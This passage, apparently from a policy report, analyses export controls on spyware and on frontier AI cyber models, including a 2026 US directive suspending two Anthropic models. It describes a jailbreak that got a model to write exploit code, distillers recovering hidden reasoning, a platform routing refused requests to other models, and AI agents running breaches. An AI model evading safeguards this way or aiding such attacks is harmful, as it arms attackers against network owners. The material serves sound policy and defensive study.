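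OpenAI and Anthropic ask applicants much the same questions. A government can also consult its intelligence agencies about the buyer and prosecute a seller who lies. But it has aims besides preventing misuse, such as increasing exports and keeping good relations with the buyer's government. It also decides before the sale. If it later withdraws the licence, it can stop updates and support, but the buyer still has the software.

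### The 2013 entries, and the defenders they caught

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 41 states (as of 2015) that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods to control. Each member writes the lists into its own law. Israel, home to many of the best-known spyware companies, is not a member, though it largely follows the lists.

In December 2013 the group added intrusion software. It defined this as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, which also either extracts or changes data, or makes a program run instructions from outside. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the new entries covered three things:

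- hardware and software for commanding and delivering intrusion software
- the technology for developing, producing or using those platforms
- the technology for developing intrusion software itself

The entries did not control finished intrusion software, so a traveller with an infected phone was not an exporter. The third item, "technology", caused most of the problems because the term includes know-how.

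The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out how the US planned to apply the entries in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada. The bureau said the entries covered penetration-testing products and "proprietary research" on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Officials could demand the relevant source code. They would look favourably on sales to American companies' subsidiaries in most countries and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, but would normally refuse anything with zero-day capabilities.

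The proposal would have covered much ordinary security work. A researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's software might have needed a licence to send the company a detailed explanation. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), so the researcher might also have needed a licence to discuss the flaw with a French colleague at the next desk. The bureau estimated that its standard application took 58 minutes to complete, but a team responding to an attack can't wait for officials to decide.

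The bureau received almost 300 comments. According to the Federal Register's summary, critics said that the entries covered more than their drafters had intended, licensing would burden legitimate business, and the control on technology could cripple security research. The US abandoned the proposal and went back to the group to renegotiate.

In December 2017 the members agreed to narrow the software and hardware entries to "command and control" tools, a term that better describes what an attacker uses to direct a break-in. They also exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response, and excluded products that only deliver basic updates.

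The drafters defined intrusion software by what it does, so the definition covered security testers as well as criminals. AI developers now face the same problem. It took four years, but the drafters largely fixed the definition in 2017 by adding exemptions based on why people were exchanging the information.

### The rules of 2021

The US issued its rule in October 2021 but delayed its effective date to March 2022 (Mohawk Global, 2022), more than eight years after the original agreement. The rule includes a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies sell to most destinations without applying for a licence. The table compares the rule with the 2015 proposal, assuming that the product falls under the entries.

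| Export from the US | 2015 proposal | 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration-testing tool to a private bank in France | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| The same tool to a private company in China | Licence needed | Licence needed, with some exceptions for defensive work and favoured users |
| The same tool to an Israeli intelligence agency | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Details of a flaw to the foreign company that must fix it | Licence probably needed | Exempt |

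The exception does not apply if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission. OpenAI and Anthropic make the same distinction between authorised and unauthorised use, and have the same difficulty enforcing it. The bureau expected the rule to have minimal impact because its scope was limited. That was good for defenders, but it also suggests that the rule was never likely to stop many sales.

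The European Union began applying the 2013 entries at the end of 2014. Its Regulation 2021/821, in force since September 2021, added a rule for surveillance products that are not on the control list. If an exporter's checks show that a buyer may intend to use such a product for internal repression or serious human-rights violations, the exporter must tell the national authorities, who can then require a licence. This makes it harder to escape control by redesigning a product. But the rule relies on exporters to look for problems that could lose them a sale, and each member state still decides on its own licences.

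Before that regulation, refusals were rare. In 2017 the Danish newspaper *Information* and partner outlets asked EU governments about exports of surveillance technology. Those that answered had approved at least 317 licences since 2014 and refused 14, or about 4%. The count includes spyware and other products, such as phone interception equipment. It leaves out any companies that didn't apply because they expected a refusal.

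### Hacking Team and FinFisher

In late 2014, Italy froze exports by the spyware company Hacking Team over human-rights concerns, but let them resume after the company lobbied officials. In spring 2016, after a 2015 leak of the company's files had exposed its customers, the economic development ministry revoked its general licence for sales outside the EU. Hacking Team could still sell within the EU and apply for permission for each sale elsewhere.

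Losing the licence probably hurt Hacking Team, but the leak had already put the company in serious trouble, so it's hard to separate the two effects. A new owner bought it in 2019 and renamed it Memento Labs. In 2025 the security company Kaspersky found Memento's spyware while investigating attacks on targets in Russia and Belarus. Memento's chief executive confirmed to TechCrunch that the spyware was Memento's, and blamed a government customer for using an old version. The licence decision therefore didn't stop the business from developing and selling spyware for long.

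Germany's case against FinFisher went further, because prosecutors pursued the company's managers. In 2017 a copy of FinSpy, spyware made by the Munich-based company, was found on a fake website aimed at supporters of Turkey's opposition. The German government said it had issued no export licence for such software since the controls began in 2015. Four campaigning and media organisations filed a criminal complaint in 2019, and investigators searched the company's premises in 2020.

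FinFisher became insolvent in early 2022, after prosecutors had moved to seize its assets. In May 2023, the prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with exporting FinSpy to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence, under a contract worth about €5 million. They alleged that the managers had disguised the deal by selling through a Bulgarian company and naming Turkey's customs authority as the end user.

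This case is probably the best evidence that licensing law can close down a spyware maker. The prosecutors only had to prove that the company had exported FinSpy without permission, not that Turkey had abused it. But they relied on outsiders to find the spyware and file a complaint, and the charges came about eight years after the alleged contract. The alleged use of a false end user also shows that a licensing system is weak when it relies on sellers to apply for licences and to do so honestly.

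### Licences that governments chose to grant

In other cases, the seller had a licence and the buyer misused the product anyway. Israel's defence ministry approved NSO's exports of Pegasus, including to Mexico and Poland, where it later turned up on the phones of journalists and opposition politicians. Greece acknowledged in 2022 that it had licensed Intellexa, the maker of the Predator spyware, to sell to Madagascar.

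These may have been political choices rather than failures of investigation. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Israel had used Pegasus licences as a diplomatic tool, and that countries such as Mexico and Panama had shifted their votes at the United Nations towards Israel after getting the spyware. The link between the licences and the votes is only circumstantial. But Israel also reportedly refused to let Ukraine buy Pegasus because it didn't want to anger Russia. If so, the government could use the licensing system to block sales effectively when it had a reason to.

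States therefore grant licences according to their own interests, which only partly overlap with those of potential victims. The overlap should be greater when the buyer is a criminal, since few governments want to arm ransomware gangs. It is smallest when the buyer is a friendly intelligence service.

Companies can also choose which state to ask for an export licence. Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, ran a surveillance business in Cyprus until police began investigating it in 2019, and then built up Intellexa in Greece. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (2024) that such "jurisdiction hopping" was a pattern across the industry, as were frequent changes of company name. AI developers could in principle do the same, but moving a frontier laboratory's data centres and staff would be far harder than moving a spyware company with a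 few dozen engineers.

### Blacklists and sanctions

The US also began penalising spyware companies directly in November 2021, when the Commerce Department put NSO and Candiru, another Israeli spyware maker, on its Entity List. American companies need a licence to sell technology to a firm on this list, and Commerce usually refuses to grant one.

NSO's position worsened quickly. The rating agency Moody's warned that it might default on its debts. L3Harris, Trenchant's owner, dropped plans to buy NSO's technology in 2022 after the White House objected. Investors had valued NSO at about $1 billion in 2019, but an American group bought it in 2025 for a reported price in the tens of millions. The listing was only one cause of this decline, as the WhatsApp lawsuit and years of bad publicity also contributed. Israel responded to the listing within weeks by cutting the number of countries to which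 its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37, according to the newspaper Calcalist.

Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment, is a clearer case. Commerce listed it in February 2024 because Egypt had used its products for mass monitoring and censorship and to target activists and politicians. Sandvine then agreed to leave dozens of countries with poor human-rights records, and Commerce removed it from the list that October. The company had made promises about responsible use before, but it changed its customers only when it was about to lose its American suppliers.

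Intellexa has been more resistant. Commerce listed it in 2023, and in 2024 the Treasury sanctioned Dilian, several associates and companies in the group, cutting them off from the American financial system. Recorded Future reported that Predator activity fell after the first sanctions but later recovered, with new servers and an apparent customer in Mozambique. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted the sanctions on three of the associates, saying they had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa.

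American policy has been inconsistent in other ways. In 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that posed a security risk or that foreign governments had abused. The US immigration agency signed a contract with Paragon in 2024, paused it for a review, and revived it in 2025.

On this record, penalties that threaten a company's suppliers, lenders or buyers have more effect than customers' promises about how they will use its product. But the evidence is mostly about the companies' finances. People still found Pegasus on journalists' phones in 2025, and a company in financial trouble may become less choosy about its customers.

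Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024. Participating states have produced a voluntary code of practice on how governments should license, buy and oversee commercial hacking tools, and more than 20 had endorsed it by spring 2025. Israel did not sign the founding declaration. The code might eventually lead to common licensing standards, which would make it harder for sellers to find a country with looser rules, but so far there is little evidence that it has affected sales.

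### What the counts show

Researchers have tried to measure the industry as a whole:

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council, 2024 | Vendors, suppliers, investors and other entities in the spyware market | 435 entities in 42 countries |
| Atlantic Council, 2025 update | The same | 561 entities in 46 countries; American investors rose from 11 to 31 |
| Carnegie Endowment, 2023 | Governments that bought spyware or digital forensics tools from 2011 to 2023 | At least 74, of which 56 bought from firms based in or connected to Israel |

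None of these studies isolates an effect of export controls. The Atlantic Council's total rose partly because of better research, since many of the entities it added had existed for years. The market might also have grown faster without controls. A proper test would compare similar companies that did and didn't face a control, or the same buyers before and after one, but sales are secret and only a few dozen vendors are well documented. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that controls have shrunk the industry, and the growing number of American investors suggests that listing two Israeli companies didn't deter all investors.

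### The letter of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to hosted AI models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models, whether they were abroad or in the US.

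Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its business customers would have found checking difficult too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that many requests reach a model through company tools and automated agents, so a foreign employee might be using it indirectly. The law firm called the case the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

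Peter Swire, a former White House adviser, said in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the administration's real goal was "to block use by everyone, Americans included". A rule that actually sorted users by nationality would have been a poor way to screen for malicious intent. The incident responders who joined the BlackCat ransomware gang were Americans, and many of the people who maintain important software are foreign nationals.

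### The government's reasons

The government was mainly concerned about a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and the White House learned of it.

Officials considered the jailbreak serious. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the administration believed that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

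The two sides also disagree about what happened on the Friday. The government says it asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company dismissed the request. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in the first call and demanded that the company take Fable down within 90 minutes. The source also said Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

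Anthropic later gave a much more specific account of the jailbreak than the government had. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Several, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration.

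Anthropic had an interest in this result. But Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. If they are right, substitution (S in the formula) was close to 1 for the behaviour that led to the ban. It would have been lower for Mythos 5's most advanced abilities, but Anthropic says the jailbreak didn't reach those. The government may have had other evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026).

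### The security experts' objections

Two days after the directive, 54 security professionals asked the government to lift it. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) summarises their open letter. The signatories accepted that Anthropic's new models were good at finding flaws and writing exploits. But they argued that finding insecure code is a basic function of any secure coding assistant, that other models could do it, and that taking the best tools away from defenders without a good reason was dangerous. They also asked for an open, scientific process for assessing AI risks. The number of signatories later passed 100.

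Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, made the argument about defenders more strongly, telling SC Media that policy restricts defenders but not attackers. Researchers made the same complaint in 2015, and it is as strong against a broad ban now as it was then. Several signatories work for companies that sell security products or use these models, so they also had a commercial interest. Their argument is weaker against a narrow restriction on writing exploits than against one that removes a whole general-purpose model.

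### Was it an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security notes that the department had used them fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Kessler said this one didn't go through the review by other departments that licence applications normally get.

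The letter's legal basis looked uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the text, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners. It also treated access to a model as the "release" of technology, although users of a hosted model never receive its parameters or source code, and the department had earlier classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

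Commerce could answer that users can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its outputs. Harvard Law Review considers this argument a stretch, because the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled programs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. Rozenshtein discusses another theory, that some outputs are themselves controlled technology. This theory would better fit a model that writes exploits, but it would support a ban on particular outputs more easily than a ban on all access.

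The older intrusion-software entries don't fit Fable well either, because they cover software "specially designed" to generate or control intrusion software, and Fable is a general-purpose model. A model trained for exploit development, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, might fit them better.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that access to a hosted model isn't a release. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

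### Lists of approved users

On 26 June the government let some Mythos 5 customers regain access, but foreign Glasswing partners had to wait. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the government's letter, which removed the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the exemption covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

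Fable stayed offline, although it had the stronger safeguards. This makes sense if the government trusted a list of known users more than it did classifiers. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials.

On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked for a limited preview and that it had told the government who was taking part. News reports went further and described the customers as approved by the administration. OpenAI hadn't named any of the roughly 20 customers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were choosing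 who got access with no law, process or oversight.

OpenAI objected too, writing that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders. It complied anyway, though Commerce doesn't appear to have sent it a formal order. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government had approved the release, but a White House official denied it, saying that "No such permission is required or granted". An executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models and set up voluntary testing before release.

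### How it ended

Commerce withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and report them, to disclose malicious use of either model, and to work with the government on future releases. Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

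The directive prevented customers from misusing Fable or Mythos while both models were offline. It may not have prevented any attacks, since Anthropic reported in September that it had found no malicious cyber activity on either model at any time. The directive's more lasting effects were a stricter classifier and closer government testing. Anthropic might have made both changes without a shutdown, but probably not as fast.

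The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, which software lacks. This is a good criticism of controls on tools that can be copied, but a hosted model does have a chokepoint, as Anthropic showed when it disabled both of its models within hours.

The threat of another letter may matter more than the first letter did. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to avoid a second shutdown. But a penalty that one office can impose by private letter depends heavily on that office's priorities. As of July, the bureau had added no one to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, while asking Congress to raise its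 enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

Congress hasn't settled whether remote access to a model is an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, and Rozenshtein infers from the need for such a bill that existing law didn't clearly cover it. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule for people who use advanced American chips and servers remotely from restricted countries. The rule could make it harder for some foreign developers to train competing models, but the Commerce Department can't order a Chinese company to withdraw a model like Kimi K2.7 as it ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable.

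## Can excluded attackers get the same capability elsewhere?

Many excluded attackers can probably get the same capability elsewhere, but they may have to wait several months, and by then the restricted models will have improved. The length of that wait largely determines S, the share of excluded attackers who find an equally good substitute.

The best-documented attempt to develop a substitute is by Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer known abroad as Z.ai. Anthropic reported in September that Zhipu tried to copy the cyber skills of leading American models before releasing its GLM-5.3 model. Zhipu's researchers turned public datasets of vulnerabilities into practice challenges, to have an American model solve them and then train on its answers.

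Zhipu's employees began with Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, but eventually gave up on it because its cyber safeguards interfered with their work. They switched to Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and another American developer's leading model because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. The other developer's model produced the answers, and Opus 4.6 mainly graded them.

The barrier worked in this case, because Zhipu didn't get what it wanted from Fable. But Zhipu switched to another model, which Anthropic doesn't name, so it's hard to tell how much Zhipu lost by switching. Anthropic also competes with Zhipu. A company that could rotate through 273 fraudulent accounts in ten days has more resources than most criminals.

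A case from biology suggests that people can automate this kind of switch. In May, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave virologists in countries it doesn't serve covert access to AI models. The platform's developer had programmed it to send a competitor's model any request that Claude would refuse, and later added a test that failed if a prohibited request reached Claude. A cyber attacker could easily write similar software. Attackers' options therefore depend on the least guarded capable model, and one strict AI developer can't do much about that.

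### Restricted and public models

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, and within weeks OpenAI had a public model, GPT-5.5, of nearly the same strength. AISI tested both on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*. That difference could easily be due to chance.

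The two models were also close on shorter tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level challenges, slightly ahead of Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview scored 73% in AISI's April evaluation, so which model scores higher probably depends on the exact set of tasks.

An attacker would still have had to get past GPT-5.5's guardrails, which Mythos Preview's approved users didn't face in the same form. An outsider who wants Mythos 5's capabilities can try to bypass the classifiers on its public counterpart, Fable 5. They can also use a less guarded model, as Zhipu did, or download an open-weight one.

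### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. They find the closed model that scores about the same as a new open-weight one, then count the time between the two releases.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the gap between open-weight and frontier models. It used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or reverse-engineering a program, and AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks like The Last Ones. The best open-weight model at the time was Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cyber index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, to estimate how far GLM-5.3 trails the frontier. Most recently, on 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026)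 compared a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot with Mythos 5 on three new ranges.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | Various | 6–10 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, ranges | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
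| Barry, Epoch's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | The closed frontier at an earlier date | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4–5 months |

A gap of 4 to 7 months is therefore a reasonable estimate for 2026, a little shorter than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic predicted in June. AISI thinks the gap has stayed about the same since July, so open-weight models are improving about as fast as closed ones.

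The estimate is rough, partly because developers release leading models only every few months. If Mythos Preview, from April, would have done as well as Mythos 5 on the new ranges, the last gap in the table would be more than six months. AISI treats its July range results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it had only a few ranges. It thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

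Each month of delay also matters more when the best models are improving quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a four-month lead lets the closed model handle tasks about 1.8 times as long, and a seven-month lead about 2.8 times. At AISI's earlier estimate of a doubling every eight months, those figures would be 1.4 and 1.8. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, so the same lead might now give a larger advantage.

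### Where the gap is wider

An average can also hide a model's complete lack of a skill. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model credit for each stage it reaches on the way to a working exploit.

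| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, flaws where the model ran its own code | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the American average for the overall score. Kimi K3 earned its 32% entirely from the earlier stages, such as making the program crash. A criminal who needs a working browser exploit gets little from a model that never reaches the final stage, although a skilled criminal might complete the exploit by hand.

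Yet Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, only about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, though it had no success on another measure. The researchers tested the American models with their safeguards off, and the public can't turn these off. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting the work. For someone without approved access, a weaker model that doesn't refuse may be more useful than a stronger one that does.

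Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated in July that a long run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if V4-Pro succeeds occasionally, but not if it can't do a necessary step.

Meanwhile, the closed models have become more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted way in. With safeguards disabled, both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also notes that no security team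 was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, an open-weight model will match it between January and April 2027. AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open-weight developers would reproduce the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Moonshot seems to have reproduced it by the autumn, at least on AISI's cyber ranges, so a lag of a few months is plausible for Astra too.

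### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot tried to limit the harm Kimi K3.1 Pro could do by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training before publishing it. Moonshot also trained a version with that material included, and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws to measure the effect of the removal.

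| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. A model that reads and writes code very well can apparently work out much of how to exploit it, even after its developer removes the most obvious examples.

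Moonshot published the weights in November, so anyone can now train the model further, perhaps on the kind of material Moonshot removed. Nobody seems to have reported how much of the missing 9.5 points this would restore. An attacker might not bother, because DeepSeek's open-weight model already scored higher on the same test.

In December, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's cyber ranges, though neither model completed the hardest one. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Kimi refused nothing and cost about $42 per successful run. On a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods turned off, Kimi succeeded in three of ten attempts.

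Kimi K3.1 Pro's size is a practical drawback for attackers. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts it in the 3-trillion-parameter class, far too large for an ordinary computer. A small gang would have to rent powerful machines or use a hosting company, which might notice what the gang was doing.

### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation means training one model on another's output. A developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models because it is much cheaper than developing the same ability from scratch. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when a competitor does it covertly on a large scale.

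The teacher model's reasoning is the most valuable thing to copy, since it shows the student model how to reach an answer. Anthropic therefore gives users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, plus a coded reference that lets Claude look up the full version later in the conversation. Moonshot got round this by saving the references and getting Claude to turn them back into full text in new conversations.

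Anthropic has disrupted distillation by seven Chinese developers since its first disclosure in February. It gives the number of exchanges (a request and its answer) for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
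| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

These numbers measure effort, not how much the student models learned. The other two developers used less direct methods. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax used a shell company to resell access to American models, apparently to harvest the exchanges.

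Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which is probably the best evidence in this area that restricting access works. Alibaba's distillation campaign used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at its peak, and when Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba moved to another. Such a campaign isn't practical if every account needs an approved organisation behind it. Anthropic could have missed a small attempt through a real customer, but would have been less likely to miss one on the scale of Alibaba's.

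However, withholding Mythos doesn't stop other developers from reproducing some of its abilities. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distilling a frontier model, which means training a student model on its outputs, can help the student gain dangerous cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about security. The student learns general reasoning, which developers can copy from the public Opus models, but it doesn't inherit the original model's safeguards.

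The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at exploits. If the American models mostly refused to write exploits, Moonshot would have had few examples to copy. The weakness didn't last long. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released three months later with much more training, scored 81% on Moonshot's test.

### What attackers did with ordinary models

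Attackers caused serious harm in 2026 with models that anyone could buy, according to Anthropic's September report. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment-card records. They also got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. In another attack, they took data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company. They then copied sign-in tokens for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The Russian espionage group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

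Some attackers used these models to find new flaws. The Changsha group, which included the two computing students, ran a long search for vulnerabilities in a major security product and confirmed several previously unknown ones in its own laboratory. It also produced working exploits for several families of network and security appliances, and tried to use exploits on government organisations' appliances. The French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to help write the exploit for the undocumented WordPress flaw, then used that exploit to create administrator accounts on at least four websites.

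Anthropic doesn't estimate how many of these attacks would have failed without AI, but it thinks AI let individuals and small groups run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

### Do attackers need the strongest models?

One view is that restricting the best models matters little, because weaker ones are good enough. The crimes in Anthropic's report support this view, as does Anthropic's opinion that AI poses a bigger risk by speeding up every stage of an attack than by mass-producing exploits. Free software such as PentAGI can already direct a model through those stages. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, argues that tests of models on their own understate the danger, because the danger also depends on a model's tools and its freedom to act. Booz Allen sells cyber services and wants the US to spend more on them, but the argument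 is sensible. Good tools might make up for using a model several months behind the best.

On the other view, restriction matters most for well-defended targets, where weaker models fail. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and Kimi K3 never finished a V8 exploit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* supports this view with results from 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol 34. On the challenges Irregular rated hard, Astra's success rate was 39%, compared with 17% for Sol. Astra also found a new flaw in a widely used database system that let it run commands on the server.

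Even Astra solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts did use Astra to break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two companies may define "hardened" differently, or OpenAI's experts may have guided the model better. Either way, the most secure systems are near the limit of what the strongest models can do, and a model six months behind would probably fail against many of them.

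Both views can be right because they are about different attacks. The formula for remaining misuse leaves out attacks that people could have managed with older tools, including most thefts that rely on a stolen password and an Opus model. A restriction on Mythos or Astra therefore can't affect those thefts, and they don't show that S is high.

For attacks that need a newer model, S depends on which model they need. Nobody has measured S directly, so the ranges below are guesses based on the test results.

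| What the attacker needs | Best substitute in December 2026 | Plausible S |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly Mythos 5's ability, enough for a small company network with ordinary protections | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0.7–0.9 |
| Roughly Astra's ability, enough for a better-defended network | No open-weight model; the attacker has to defeat a public model's safeguards | 0.1–0.3 |

In June, S for Mythos 5's level of ability was probably much lower, perhaps close to the range in the second row. In the earlier examples, a rise in S of that size was enough for a restriction to go from preventing most attacks to preventing few.

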